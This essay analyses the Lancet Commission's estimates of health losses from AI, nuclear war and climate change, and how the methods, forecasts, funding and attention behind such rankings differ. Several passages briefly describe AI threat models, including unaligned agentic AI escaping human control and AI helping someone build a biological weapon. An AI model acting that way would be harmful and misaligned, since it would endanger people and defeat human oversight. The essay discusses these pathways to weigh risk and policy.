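The Commission left some very large causes of death off its list. It excluded the most common form of heart disease and several cancers because governments already give them a lot of attention and money, and asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely and so hard to prevent. It also considered "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, but decided it was too early to include them, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with Murray. The list is therefore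 a guide to where new policy might help most, rather than to what will kill the most people.

### Healthy years and amenable burden

The Commission's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with illness or disability × severity

Someone who dies at 50 and would otherwise have lived to 80 loses 30 DALYs. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition that researchers rate at 0.2 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death) loses two. The world lost 2.88 billion DALYs to all causes in 2021, according to *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary*. The Commission's other co-chair, Natalia Kanem, said at the launch that the world had lost roughly 500 million to COVID-19.

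For each threat, the Commission imagined the best and worst futures it considered plausible. The difference between them is the amenable burden, the part of the loss that policy could prevent:

amenable burden = DALYs lost in the worst plausible future − DALYs lost in the best plausible future

World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the results as "expected" DALYs, which normally means that each loss is multiplied by its probability. For example, the Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths by 2100. This figure is an average across possible outcomes, so a 1.6% chance of a war that killed all 8.2 billion people alive today would produce about the same number, as would a higher chance of a less deadly war.

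Most of the figures below come from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

| Threat | Amenable burden, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Natural pandemics | About the same as AI |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
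| Cuts to international health aid | Up to 1.5 |

The entry for natural pandemics, from CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, is approximate. CNN also puts obesity at about the same level as AI, although obesity's figure is more than twice AI's.

The AI figure is equivalent to about 20 COVID-19 pandemics over 75 years, and the climate change figure to about four. Per year, that is about 140 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) for AI and 25 million for climate change, or roughly 5% and 1% of the DALYs the world lost to illness and early death in 2021.

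These are catastrophes in a much weaker sense than Kemp and colleagues use. If each early death means 40 lost years of healthy life, the Commission's threshold of a billion DALYs corresponds to 25 million deaths, spread over three-quarters of a century. The lower of Kemp and colleagues' thresholds, the death of a tenth of humanity, corresponds to about 33 billion DALYs, more than any figure in the table. The table includes AI and nuclear war because they might cause a global catastrophe, but obesity, which could not, ranks first.

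The Commission says it does not aim to rank the threats. Infobae gives two reasons for caution: the estimates depend on choices that governments have yet to make, and the threats overlap, since a climate disaster or a recession can worsen hunger and disease. But a common unit makes it easy to rank them, and press coverage of the launch highlighted the largest numbers.

### Why AI and nuclear war stand apart

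The Commission arranged its findings as a pyramid. Nuclear war and the malicious use of AI are at the top, as the only two threats it thinks could cause human extinction by 2100. The other 15 threats are below them, and the wider range of causes that shape people's health is at the base. Kanem called the risk of extinction this century "non-zero", and an editorial in The Lancet described the likelihood of both dangers as low.

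A nuclear war could drive humanity towards extinction through famine. Smoke would block sunlight, and harvests would fail even in countries far from the fighting. The Commission had some historical evidence to use, having counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. However, it judged international crises more dangerous than accidents.

The Commission describes several ways AI could cause disaster. AI could help someone create a biological weapon, or failures could spread through hospitals and other essential services that depend on it. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's description of the "final pathway" as "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". The word "malicious" is misleading because an AI system could escape human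 control without anyone intending harm. The figure of 10.4 billion is not an estimate of misuse alone.

The evidence for these two threats also differs in kind. Where enough historical data existed, the Commission relied on forecasting methods from Murray's institute. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022-2050*, an earlier forecast from the Global Burden of Disease study, illustrates the approach. Researchers projected income, education, fertility and exposure to known health risks in each country, then used past patterns to estimate future deaths and illness from each disease. They ran the whole calculation with 500 versions of the inputs to give every result an uncertainty range.

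No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, so the Commission used qualitative assessments and expert judgement, according to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*. The same column can therefore list a figure based on decades of hospital and death records beside one based on the opinions of a few dozen people.

### How much depends on the odds of extinction

As Anderson explains, the Commission took its odds of extinction from AI by 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put them at 0.4% and AI experts at 3%. The Commission acknowledges a "wide divergence" among forecasters. Press accounts of its work report these odds and the total of 10.4 billion DALYs, but not the calculation that connects them.

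A rough calculation shows how much the choice of odds matters. It is an illustration and not the Commission's method. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and suppose that each has an average of 40 healthy years left to lose:

8.2 billion people × 40 years × 3% ≈ 9.8 billion DALYs

8.2 billion people × 40 years × 0.4% ≈ 1.3 billion DALYs

Based on the AI experts' odds, the expected loss of healthy years from AI is about five times the Commission's climate figure of 1.89 billion, but it is lower than the climate figure based on the odds from superforecasters in the same tournament. The two losses would be equal if the chance of extinction from AI were about 0.58%.

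The Commission could have reached 10.4 billion without using the AI experts' 3%, even though that 3% gives a close result, 9.8 billion. The Commission's nuclear figures work out at about 70 DALYs per death (9.35 billion ÷ 133 million), probably in part because they include injury and illness among survivors. If extinction also meant a loss of 70 DALYs per person, a 1.8% chance of it would give 10.4 billion, and 1.8% is far from either group's answer.

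The calculation also leaves out disasters that most people would survive. In the tournament, superforecasters put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 2.13%, and AI experts put them at 12%. If every AI catastrophe short of extinction killed exactly a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' total would rise from 1.3 billion DALYs to about 1.9 billion, which matches the total for climate change.

The odds also predate ChatGPT. Because AI has progressed since then, the forecasters' later answers are more relevant than their original ones. Those later answers were 1% and 6% if AI can cheaply replace human labour by 2070.

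The table shows the loss from AI, in billions of DALYs, under each of these assumptions. The climate figure for comparison is 1.89 billion.

| Assumption | Superforecasters' odds | AI experts' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only, 40 years lost per person | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| Extinction only, 70 years lost per person | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| 40 years, adding disasters that kill a tenth of humanity | 1.9 | 12.8 |
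| 40 years, if AI can cheaply replace human labour by 2070 | 3.3 | 19.7 |

AI ranks clearly below climate change in only one of the eight results, so the superforecasters' odds support putting climate change first less strongly than the simplest version of the calculation suggests.

However, all eight results include the whole risk from AI, while an amenable burden should include only the part that policy can remove. If policy could remove only half, the ranking would depend entirely on which group's forecasts are used, because every result in the superforecasters' column would fall below the climate figure and every result in the AI experts' column would stay above it.

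### The climate figure has its own assumptions

The Commission's figure of 1.89 billion DALYs is the difference between a world that warms by about 1.8 °C and one that warms by 4.4 °C. For climate change, the important choices are which two futures to compare and which harms to count, whereas most of the uncertainty about AI is over whether a catastrophe will happen at all.

Using 4.4 °C as the worst case makes the risk from climate change look larger. That figure is the IPCC's central estimate for the discarded successor to RCP8.5, whereas current policies point to 2.8 °C or less. If harm rose in proportion to temperature, cutting warming from 2.8 °C to 1.8 °C would prevent about 0.7 billion DALYs, not the 1.89 billion estimated for a cut from 4.4 °C. The true figure would probably be even smaller, because each extra degree tends to do more harm than the last. The earlier Global Burden of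 Disease forecast used a more cautious comparison, between a middle path for emissions and a very low one.

The climate and AI figures may also differ in how they account for probability. Europa Press says that the estimates for AI and nuclear war account for both impact and likelihood, but describes the climate estimate only as the saving from one temperature instead of another. If the Commission did not reduce that saving to reflect the low chance of reaching 4.4 °C, it compared the full cost of a bad climate future with a small fraction of the cost of a bad AI future.

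Air pollution also raises the climate figure of 1.89 billion, which includes losses from both polluted air and extreme heat. Some of those losses would occur without any warming. Air pollution is a separate threat among the 17, so the same deaths may be counted under both.

However, the climate figure would be higher if the Commission had counted the harms it left out. It could not fully measure the effects of drought, water shortages, crop losses and displacement, and it excluded mental health. Crop losses could matter a great deal, because childhood undernutrition accounted for about two-fifths of the extra deaths in WHO's 2014 assessment. If the Commission missed a similar share, the climate figure should be more than 50% larger, or about 3 billion DALYs.

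That is still far short of 10.4 billion. If a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity amounts to 33 billion DALYs, warming would need more than a 20% chance of causing one by 2100 to close the rest of the gap. Even people who worry about such a disaster rarely think it that likely. Lowering the estimated odds of an AI catastrophe would bring the two risks together much more easily than raising the estimated harm from climate change.

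### What healthy years leave out

A DALY measures harm to people who exist. If everyone died in 2060, the total would include the years they lost but nothing for the children and grandchildren they would have had. This makes little difference for a heatwave, but for extinction it leaves out nearly everyone who would ever have lived. For readers who give weight to future generations, 10.4 billion is therefore a small part of the harm an AI catastrophe could do.

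Stopping in 2100 also leaves out later climate damage. Without deep emissions cuts, losses will keep accumulating and will worsen other threats such as forced migration. Extending the period would raise both figures, but it would raise AI's much more if there is any real chance of extinction.

The Commission lists natural pandemics and climate change separately, so any new disease that warming helps cause counts as a natural pandemic. If natural pandemics account for about 10 billion DALYs and climate change were responsible for a fifth of that, climate change's total would roughly double to 4 billion. To match AI's total, it would have to be responsible for more than four-fifths, which is far more than the evidence on spillover supports.

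Human-caused pandemics fit the list less well. A virus made with AI's help counts under AI, but a laboratory accident that didn't involve AI has no obvious place among the 17 threats.

The risks from AI and nuclear war also overlap. The Commission names the use of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a nuclear war could start, and it also lists autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI. Adding the two figures could therefore count the same war twice. The total risk from AI would include some of the nuclear figure, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

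On this scale, damage to nature counts only when it harms human health. A dead coral reef adds no DALYs unless people lose food, income or protection from storms, and the extinction of a frog species adds none. Climate change destroys far more of the living world than AI does, so anyone who values nature for its own sake should rank climate change higher than it ranks here.

The figure for malicious use also leaves out AI's benefits, though the Commission calls its potential to improve health "enormous". The expected loss of 10.4 billion DALYs is about 5% of the world's disease burden over 75 years at the present rate. If AI reduced that burden by 5% through better drugs and earlier diagnosis, the gain would match the loss. This is quite plausible, and it affects any judgement about whether AI is good for health overall. The danger is still just as worth preventing, since people could have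 these benefits without the catastrophe.

### Six hazards without a common number

Two years before the Commission's launch, the US government received a comparison in a very different format. RAND (2024) summarised what researchers knew about six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The Department of Homeland Security had asked for outside help with an assessment of global catastrophic risk that Congress had ordered.

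According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the law defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. It set no minimum number of deaths. It used "existential risk" only for human extinction, a narrower definition than Ord's.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers each hazard's causes and uncertainties, and whether the risk is likely to change over the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible". It doesn't use a single unit or give a total, so readers can't use it to say that one hazard is five times as bad as another.

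Describing each hazard separately shows how much the quality of the evidence varies. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, while forecasts about AI rest mostly on judgement. When both risks are listed in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the estimates look equally reliable. Separate descriptions also help officials who have to prepare for a particular hazard, because they need to know how it might begin and what could make it worse.

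RAND and the Commission also looked at different parts of the climate problem. RAND covered the sudden and severe changes that Congress had asked about, which are closest to the tail risk. The Commission measured mostly heat and pollution, which harm people every year, and left out much of what would make extreme warming catastrophic. Even together, the two accounts don't establish the total danger from climate change.

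RAND and the Commission also classify pandemics differently. RAND's pandemic category includes natural outbreaks and those caused by synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. An engineered virus is therefore a pandemic risk for RAND, but the Commission would count it as an AI risk if AI had helped to make it. RAND's chapter on AI also discusses pandemics, along with nuclear war, environmental damage, the disruption of governments and economies, and the loss of human control over the future. It treats AI largely as something that could make the other hazards worse.

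RAND's format falls short when money is limited. A minister who can afford only one new programme has to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a smaller loss that is nearly certain. The Commission's scale allows that comparison. It also lets critics test whether changing one number, such as the odds of extinction, changes the result, which they can't do with six separate descriptions.

RAND did conclude that global catastrophic risk from all six hazards combined had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the following decade. This conclusion doesn't depend on choosing between 0.4% and 3%, because people can agree that a risk is rising without agreeing on how large it is.

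## From the size of a risk to its priority

Even if everyone agreed on which risk was larger, a government or charity would still have to decide where its next million dollars would do the most good. Work on the larger risk may already be well funded, or nobody may know how to reduce that risk. Researchers in the effective altruism movement usually compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, and often add urgency. Scale is how much harm a problem will do if nobody makes any further effort. Tractability is how much of that harm extra effort would prevent, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. Urgency is how much people lose by waiting.

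The first three fit into one formula:

good done by an extra dollar = scale × tractability ÷ present spending

Tractability here means the share of the harm that a given percentage increase in spending could prevent. Dividing by present spending accounts for neglectedness, because an extra million doubles a budget of one million but hardly changes one of a hundred billion. The figures in this example are invented.

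| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths without further effort | 10 million | 1 million |
| Present spending | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Share of deaths prevented by 1% more spending | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Extra $1 million as a share of spending | 0.001% | 1% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 5 | 500 |

The smaller risk kills a tenth as many people, but spending the extra million on it saves a hundred times as many lives. The advantage would disappear if the smaller risk were also a hundred times harder to reduce. That is possible for a danger nobody understands well, so neglect alone is a poor reason to spend. The formula also assumes that extra money does less good as a field grows. This is usually true, because people fund the best ideas first, but solar panels became cheap partly because governments paid for so many of them.

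A risk's urgency is a separate question from its size. The historian Cole (2025) writes in *AI Will Only Intensify Climate Change. The Tech Moguls Don’t Care* that, at the 2025 rate of emissions, people would use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C of warming in three years and the budget for 1.7 °C in nine. Even after the world has missed a target, preventing the next tenth of a degree is still worthwhile. Some of the worst climate changes are also slow, and *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points* does not consider rising seas an existential risk in the near term. If AI systems that people can't control arrive within a few years, safety research finished afterwards may be worthless. AI is therefore the more urgent problem for anyone who expects such systems soon, but not for others.

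### Present deaths and hypothetical ones

The environmental policy scholar Leah Stokes complains that AI is taking all the attention. According to Harlan, she pointed to the deadly European heatwaves of summer 2026 and an avalanche in Nepal, and argued that climate change, unlike AI, is not a hypothetical threat. She is right that warming already kills people, but her conclusion also depends on the premise that current harm should take priority over possible harm.

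Few people accept this premise about other dangers. Governments work to prevent nuclear war although there has never been one between two nuclear-armed states. *Big bang, low bar* answers critics who dismiss the danger from AI as "purely hypothetical" by arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the more unlikely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This principle has limits. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than the heat deaths that warming already causes in an average month.

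Stokes's premise also supports a different climate policy from the one most campaigners want. Past emissions caused the heat deaths of 2026, and cutting emissions now would save few of next summer's victims, apart from those who benefit from cleaner air. Cooling centres, heat warnings and clinics would save more. Yet Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* reports that in 2023 the world put $1.78 trillion into limiting warming (mitigation) and only about $65 billion into protecting people from it (adaptation). The case for most of the mitigation spending is that it will help people who are alive in 2060 or 2100. It is a good case, but it relies on forecasts, as the case for AI safety does.

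### A known remedy and an unknown one

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that he didn't want to play down climate change but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He said the answer to climate change was to stop burning carbon, but that it was not at all clear what people should do about AI (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*).

Not knowing how to fix a problem makes it less tractable, which on its own is a reason to spend less on it. But if research could find a remedy and little time is left, not knowing is a reason to spend more. Hinton clearly believed both conditions held. He thought the danger was close enough to justify working very hard at once, and he wanted companies to spend as much on safety as on development. His argument therefore depends mainly on timing, and someone who expects dangerous AI in 2090 could accept everything else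 he said and still put climate change first.

The remedies for climate change and AI also differ less than they seem to. Governments have known for decades that they should burn less carbon, but energy-related emissions still reached a record in 2024. Stopping AI development is an equally simple remedy. McKibben, who calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced, thinks there are good reasons to stop. But Hinton called even a pause unrealistic, because China would continue if the United States stopped.

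Climate change is more tractable than AI risk in that a partial effort by one country is more likely to help. A country that halves its emissions reduces warming a little whatever its neighbours do, and it may save money, since clean power is often the cheapest kind. Slowing its AI companies, however, may make it very little safer if rival countries speed up.

### Gates and human welfare

Shortly before the 2025 UN climate summit, by contrast, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote that warming is serious but "will not lead to humanity's demise", and that poverty and disease will remain bigger problems for most poor people (*Three tough truths about climate*, 28 October 2025). Gates, whose foundation pays for health programmes in poor countries, wanted aid money to go wherever it improves lives most. Fortune (2025) noted that he had published a book-length plan for cutting emissions only four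 years earlier.

Gates argued that aid to poor countries was less than 1% of rich countries' budgets even at its peak and is now shrinking. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, will have 25% less money over five years than over the previous five. Later figures support him on the trend, with development aid falling by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026). Gates also cited University of Chicago research in which projected climate deaths fell by more than half once the researchers allowed for economic growth in poor countries. If prosperity protects people that well, improving farming and health care is also a way to reduce climate deaths.

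Climate scientists mostly agreed that warming won't end humanity, but objected to using extinction as the test. In Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025), a panel discussion, Katharine Hayhoe said she had never seen a scientific paper predicting human extinction from climate change in this century or the next couple. Her colleague Daniel Swain complained that Gates's framing leaves out every outcome between "fine" and the end of the world. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate* (2025), Hulme was more sympathetic to Gates and agreed that the risk is real but not existential. The point about extinction does little to support Gates's argument, because he wants more money for malaria, which won't end humanity either.

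Gates's argument depends far more on climate and health competing for the same money. Hausfather (2025), in *On the Gates climate memo*, replied that they mostly don't. Rich and middle-income countries spend nearly all the money for clean energy at home, on things like power lines and electric cars. If the United States cut its renewable energy subsidies, it would be very unlikely to send the savings to African clinics. Hausfather accepted the argument for the small amount that does go to the poorest countries, where he thinks adaptation should come before cutting emissions. Gates's argument therefore probably holds for aid budgets but not for climate spending as a whole.

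Hayhoe's second objection was that Gates treats climate change as the last in a row of buckets to be filled. She described it as a hole in all the other buckets, because it worsens hunger, disease and poverty. Mann (2025), a climate scientist writing in *Nature*, likewise calls climate and health inseparable, though his statement that warming exacerbated COVID-19 goes beyond the evidence. Hayhoe's image is useful, but priorities also depend on how much warming worsens each problem. If warming adds a tenth to the burden of a disease, treating the disease may still save more lives per dollar than slowing the warming.

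Mann quotes Gates as willing to "let the temperature go up 0.1 degree to get rid of malaria". A rough calculation supports Gates. Bressler's two scenarios differ by 74 million deaths and 1.7 °C, or about 4.4 million deaths by 2100 for each tenth of a degree. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, which would total about 45 million by 2100 if that rate continued. But Bressler counted only the direct effects of heat and cold, the extra warming would last for centuries after 2100, and nobody can end malaria simply by accepting another tenth of a degree.

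Stokes and Gates both start from the suffering of people alive today. Stokes concludes that climate change should come before AI, while Gates concludes that poverty and disease should come before climate change.

Ten months later Gates called dealing with AI's risks "the world's top priority" and said that AI and global health were the only two issues he would press on world leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). In a new essay he warned of biological attacks, cyberattacks and systems that people struggle to control, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026). In 2025 he had wanted the world to tackle problems in proportion to the suffering they cause. AI has caused little so far, so his new position makes sense only if he also counts the suffering it might cause. By the same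 rule he should count the possibility that warming turns out much worse than expected. Hausfather, who sees emissions cuts partly as insurance against that possibility, had criticised him for neglecting it.

### Money and people

Climate finance passed $2 trillion for the first time in 2024 and reached an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025, according to Climate Policy Initiative (2026). Growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to 2 or 3% in 2025. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, the organisation's full report, estimates that at least $6.2 trillion is needed, about three times the present amount. Renewable energy alone accounts for more than 16 million jobs, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

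Nobody tracks spending on AI safety as thoroughly. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The number has probably grown a good deal since. If each of those 1,100 people cost $300,000 a year, the total would be about $330 million. Even if the true figure were ten times that, climate change would still get more than 600 times as much money.

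That ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because the two totals measure different things. About 85% of climate investment is spent in the country it comes from, much of it by private companies and households. A family that buys an electric car needed a car anyway, and a power company that builds a solar farm expects to sell the electricity. Only the extra amount they pay, or the extra clean energy they choose, is an effort against climate change. AI safety has almost no commercial spending of this kind, though some ordinary work on making AI products reliable also makes them safer. Comparing research with research, or donations with donations, would be fairer and would almost certainly give a much smaller ratio.

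Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, contrasts forty years of climate institutions, treaties and disclosure laws with the little that exists for AI, though he admits that the climate effort is still insufficient. His argument is strong on the gap in institutions and money, which is so wide that correcting the totals is unlikely to close it. But the gap supports spending more on AI risk only if the extra money would reduce the danger.

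A fuller account would also include money that makes each problem worse. Technology companies are spending trillions of dollars on data centres for more powerful AI, and energy companies invest heavily in making oil and gas cheaper to produce. Measured by political attention, climate change was the neglected problem when the presidents of China and the United States prepared to meet in September 2026. Harlan reported that they were expected to discuss AI safety but unlikely to discuss climate change.

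### Whether AI takes attention from climate change

Many climate campaigners fear that warnings about AI reduce concern about climate change. The best-known experiments on distraction tested a related worry, that talk of AI ending humanity makes people care less about the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

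The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which most people found more worrying throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

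This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but much weaker evidence about climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but the main text of their article doesn't give the results. They also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas campaigners worry about months of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Editors' space and ministers' time are limited, even if readers can worry about two things at once.

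Newspapers are covering climate change less. *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026), a monthly summary from the Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, which tracks newspapers around the world, reports that coverage in March 2026 was 38% lower than a year earlier. The June summary, *It reads like satire* (2026), reports a fall of nearly 32% for the first half of the year, and *Windfall war profits* (2026) reports a 25% fall for the first eight months.

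The timing of changes in climate coverage doesn't fit the simple explanation that AI displaced it. In American news, climate change peaked at 3.4% of coverage in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and fell to just under 1% in January 2026, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). Worldwide climate coverage then rose in May and June 2026 while AI was still in the news, and by June it was only 13% below the previous year's level.

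Several other causes are possible. The war with Iran filled the newspapers in March. Covering Climate Now's *A burning house, a quiet media, a silenced majority* (2026) describes how the Washington Post cut its climate team during wider layoffs. CBS had dismissed its own climate team the previous autumn. American politicians also talk about climate change less. *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, by a writer who follows the Colorado data, does not settle on a cause, which seems right. AI may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other causes.

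The public is still concerned about climate change, even though it gets less coverage. The Nation's *We Can’t Surrender to Climate Destruction* cites a 2026 study in which 65% of American adults were concerned that climate change would harm their own health.

The Spectator Australia columnist complains of the opposite, that the weather gets coverage that AI should get. The weekend after the New York Times reported the drone killings in Ukraine, he counted 156 articles about hosepipe bans and only a few paragraphs about the drone. But articles about hot weather often aren't about climate change. Three in four British newspaper articles on that summer's record heatwave didn't mention it, according to the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit's *Three in four UK newspaper articles on record-breaking heatwave didn’t mention climate* (2026).

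### The weight of future generations

The AI safety researcher Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that all other efforts to make society resilient are pointless if humanity dies out. How much this changes the ranking depends on how much future generations should count.

Suppose a government could either save 20 million lives today or reduce the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. About 8.2 billion people are alive and about 130 million are born each year. The table shows how many lives the second choice would save on average if births stay at that level.

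| Weight given to future people | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 million |
| 3% less for each year until their birth | 12.5 million |
| 1% less for each year until their birth | 21 million |
| Equal weight for the next 1,000 years | 138 million |

Saving lives today is clearly better in the first two rows, the choices are about equal in the third, and reducing the risk of extinction is far better in the last. Economists commonly use rates between 1 and 3% to compare costs and benefits over time, and the answer can change depending on which rate in that range is used.

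Philosophers disagree about the right weight. Thorstad lists several views on which a future without humans would not be a catastrophe. One is that creating happy people does not make the world better, so nobody loses anything by never being born. Someone who holds this view can still think extinction is terrible for those who die, and would use the first row.

Future generations also matter for climate change, because carbon dioxide emitted now will warm the planet for centuries. Hausfather warns against accepting nearly irreversible long-term harm in exchange for near-term benefits. But people in 2300 can still live good lives on a hotter planet, whereas human extinction would mean they never exist. Giving future people more weight therefore raises the priority of both problems, and raises AI's more if AI is the likelier cause of extinction. It adds much less to the priority of preventing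 an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, since the survivors could still have descendants.

Giving everyone equal weight still doesn't make preventing extinction an "overriding" priority. The calculation assumed that the government knew how to reduce the risk by 0.1 points. If its programme had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the 138 million would fall to 14 million, and saving 20 million lives today would again be the better choice.

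### Measures against any pandemic

Some of the most useful measures against pandemics, such as disease surveillance, work whether the virus came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker using a chatbot. Laboratories can test patients and sewage for unfamiliar genetic material and find an outbreak before doctors recognise it. If cases double every three days, finding the outbreak two weeks earlier means starting the response with about a twenty-fifth as many infections. Early warning helps only if governments act on it, and many were slow to act in 2020.

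Vaccine capacity is another priority. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine was approved 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce that to 100 days by preparing designs, trials and factories in advance. Speed matters even more against a deliberate release, because an attacker could start outbreaks in several cities at once. The cuts to Gavi make a fast response harder, since the clinics that give children routine vaccines would also have to deliver emergency ones.

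Clean indoor air would work against the viruses that spread most easily, without anyone having to identify them first. Buildings can bring in more fresh air, filter it or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Buonanno and colleagues (2022) compared Italian classrooms during the COVID-19 pandemic and found about 80% less infection in those with the best ventilation than in those that relied on open windows. Only a few hundred of the more than 10,000 classrooms had mechanical ventilation. Students also catch viruses elsewhere, so the effect on a whole epidemic would be much smaller, but it could still determine whether the epidemic grows or shrinks. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, cutting transmission by 40% reduces that to 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks. If each infects three others, the same cut leaves 1.8 and the epidemic keeps growing, though more slowly.

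Clean air doesn't protect people from mosquitoes, which carry the diseases that respond most clearly to warming. None of these measures would stop a heatwave or an AI system that people had lost control of, so people would still have to choose which problem to prioritize for catastrophes other than pandemics. Even then, climate and AI policies may compete less than the rivalry between their supporters suggests. Gates wants governments to review any AI system that someone could use to start a pandemic, which would require laws and skilled staff but take very little money away from building wind farms.

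Whether AI or climate change adds more to pandemic risk matters less when the same measures work against pandemics of any cause, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the risk of a severe pandemic is 1.2% a year, of which AI adds 0.2 percentage points and warming adds 0.1. If surveillance, vaccines and clean air together prevented a tenth of all pandemics, they would reduce the risk by 0.12 points. That is more than warming's whole contribution, and a policy aimed only at AI would have to remove 60% of AI's contribution to match it. The benefit would be the same if the two contributions were swapped, and three-quarters of it would come from preventing pandemics that neither AI nor climate change had caused.

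## Deciding what evidence would change the ranking

People who think AI adds more pandemic risk than climate change does should be able to say, before a study's results come out, which result would make them less sure. Otherwise they can fit almost any result to the view they already hold. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, when the 2025 laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners no significant help, some people concluded that hands-on skill is a strong barrier, while others blamed the weakness of that year's models.

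### How far one result should move an opinion

The standard method for changing an opinion in proportion to evidence is Bayesian updating. A person starts with a prior, which is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence, and converts it to odds by dividing the chance that the claim is true by the chance that it is false. A probability of 60% gives odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. They then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be in each case:

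likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the opinion unchanged, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

Suppose someone is 60% confident in the claim that AI will add more than warming does to the risk of a pandemic that kills ten million people by 2050. A trial then finds no improvement among beginners who use AI. The claim could still be true, because AI might add risk by helping trained people or by causing accidents. Suppose also that AI has a 50% chance of tripling beginners' odds of success if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, and that otherwise it doesn't help them at all.

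The trial might also miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that theirs had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which leaves a 27% chance of missing it. If AI doesn't help, a trial run to the usual statistical standard will correctly find nothing about 95% of the time. The probability of finding no uplift is therefore:

if the claim is true: 0.5 × 27% + 0.5 × 95% = 61%

if the claim is false: 0.2 × 27% + 0.8 × 95% ≈ 81%

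The likelihood ratio is 61 ÷ 81, or about 0.75, so the odds fall from 1.5 to about 1.12 and the probability from 60% to 53%. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller effect, which the trial would probably miss, and for an imaginary trial that never makes a mistake.

| Trial | Probability of the claim if the trial finds no uplift | Probability of the claim if it finds uplift |
|---|---|---|
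| 2025 design, if AI can only double the odds | 57% | 73% |
| 2025 design, if AI can triple the odds | 53% | 76% |
| A trial that never makes a mistake | 48% | 79% |

Even the perfect trial would leave this person close to evenly divided, because their view never depended only on beginners. Finding uplift would change their view more than finding none, which is the result they expected. If they treat the trial as evidence and one result would make them more worried, the other has to make them at least a little less worried.

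The 2025 result should change opinions about current AI even less, because newer models avoid some of the old mistakes. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reached more worrying conclusions in its own studies of beginners.

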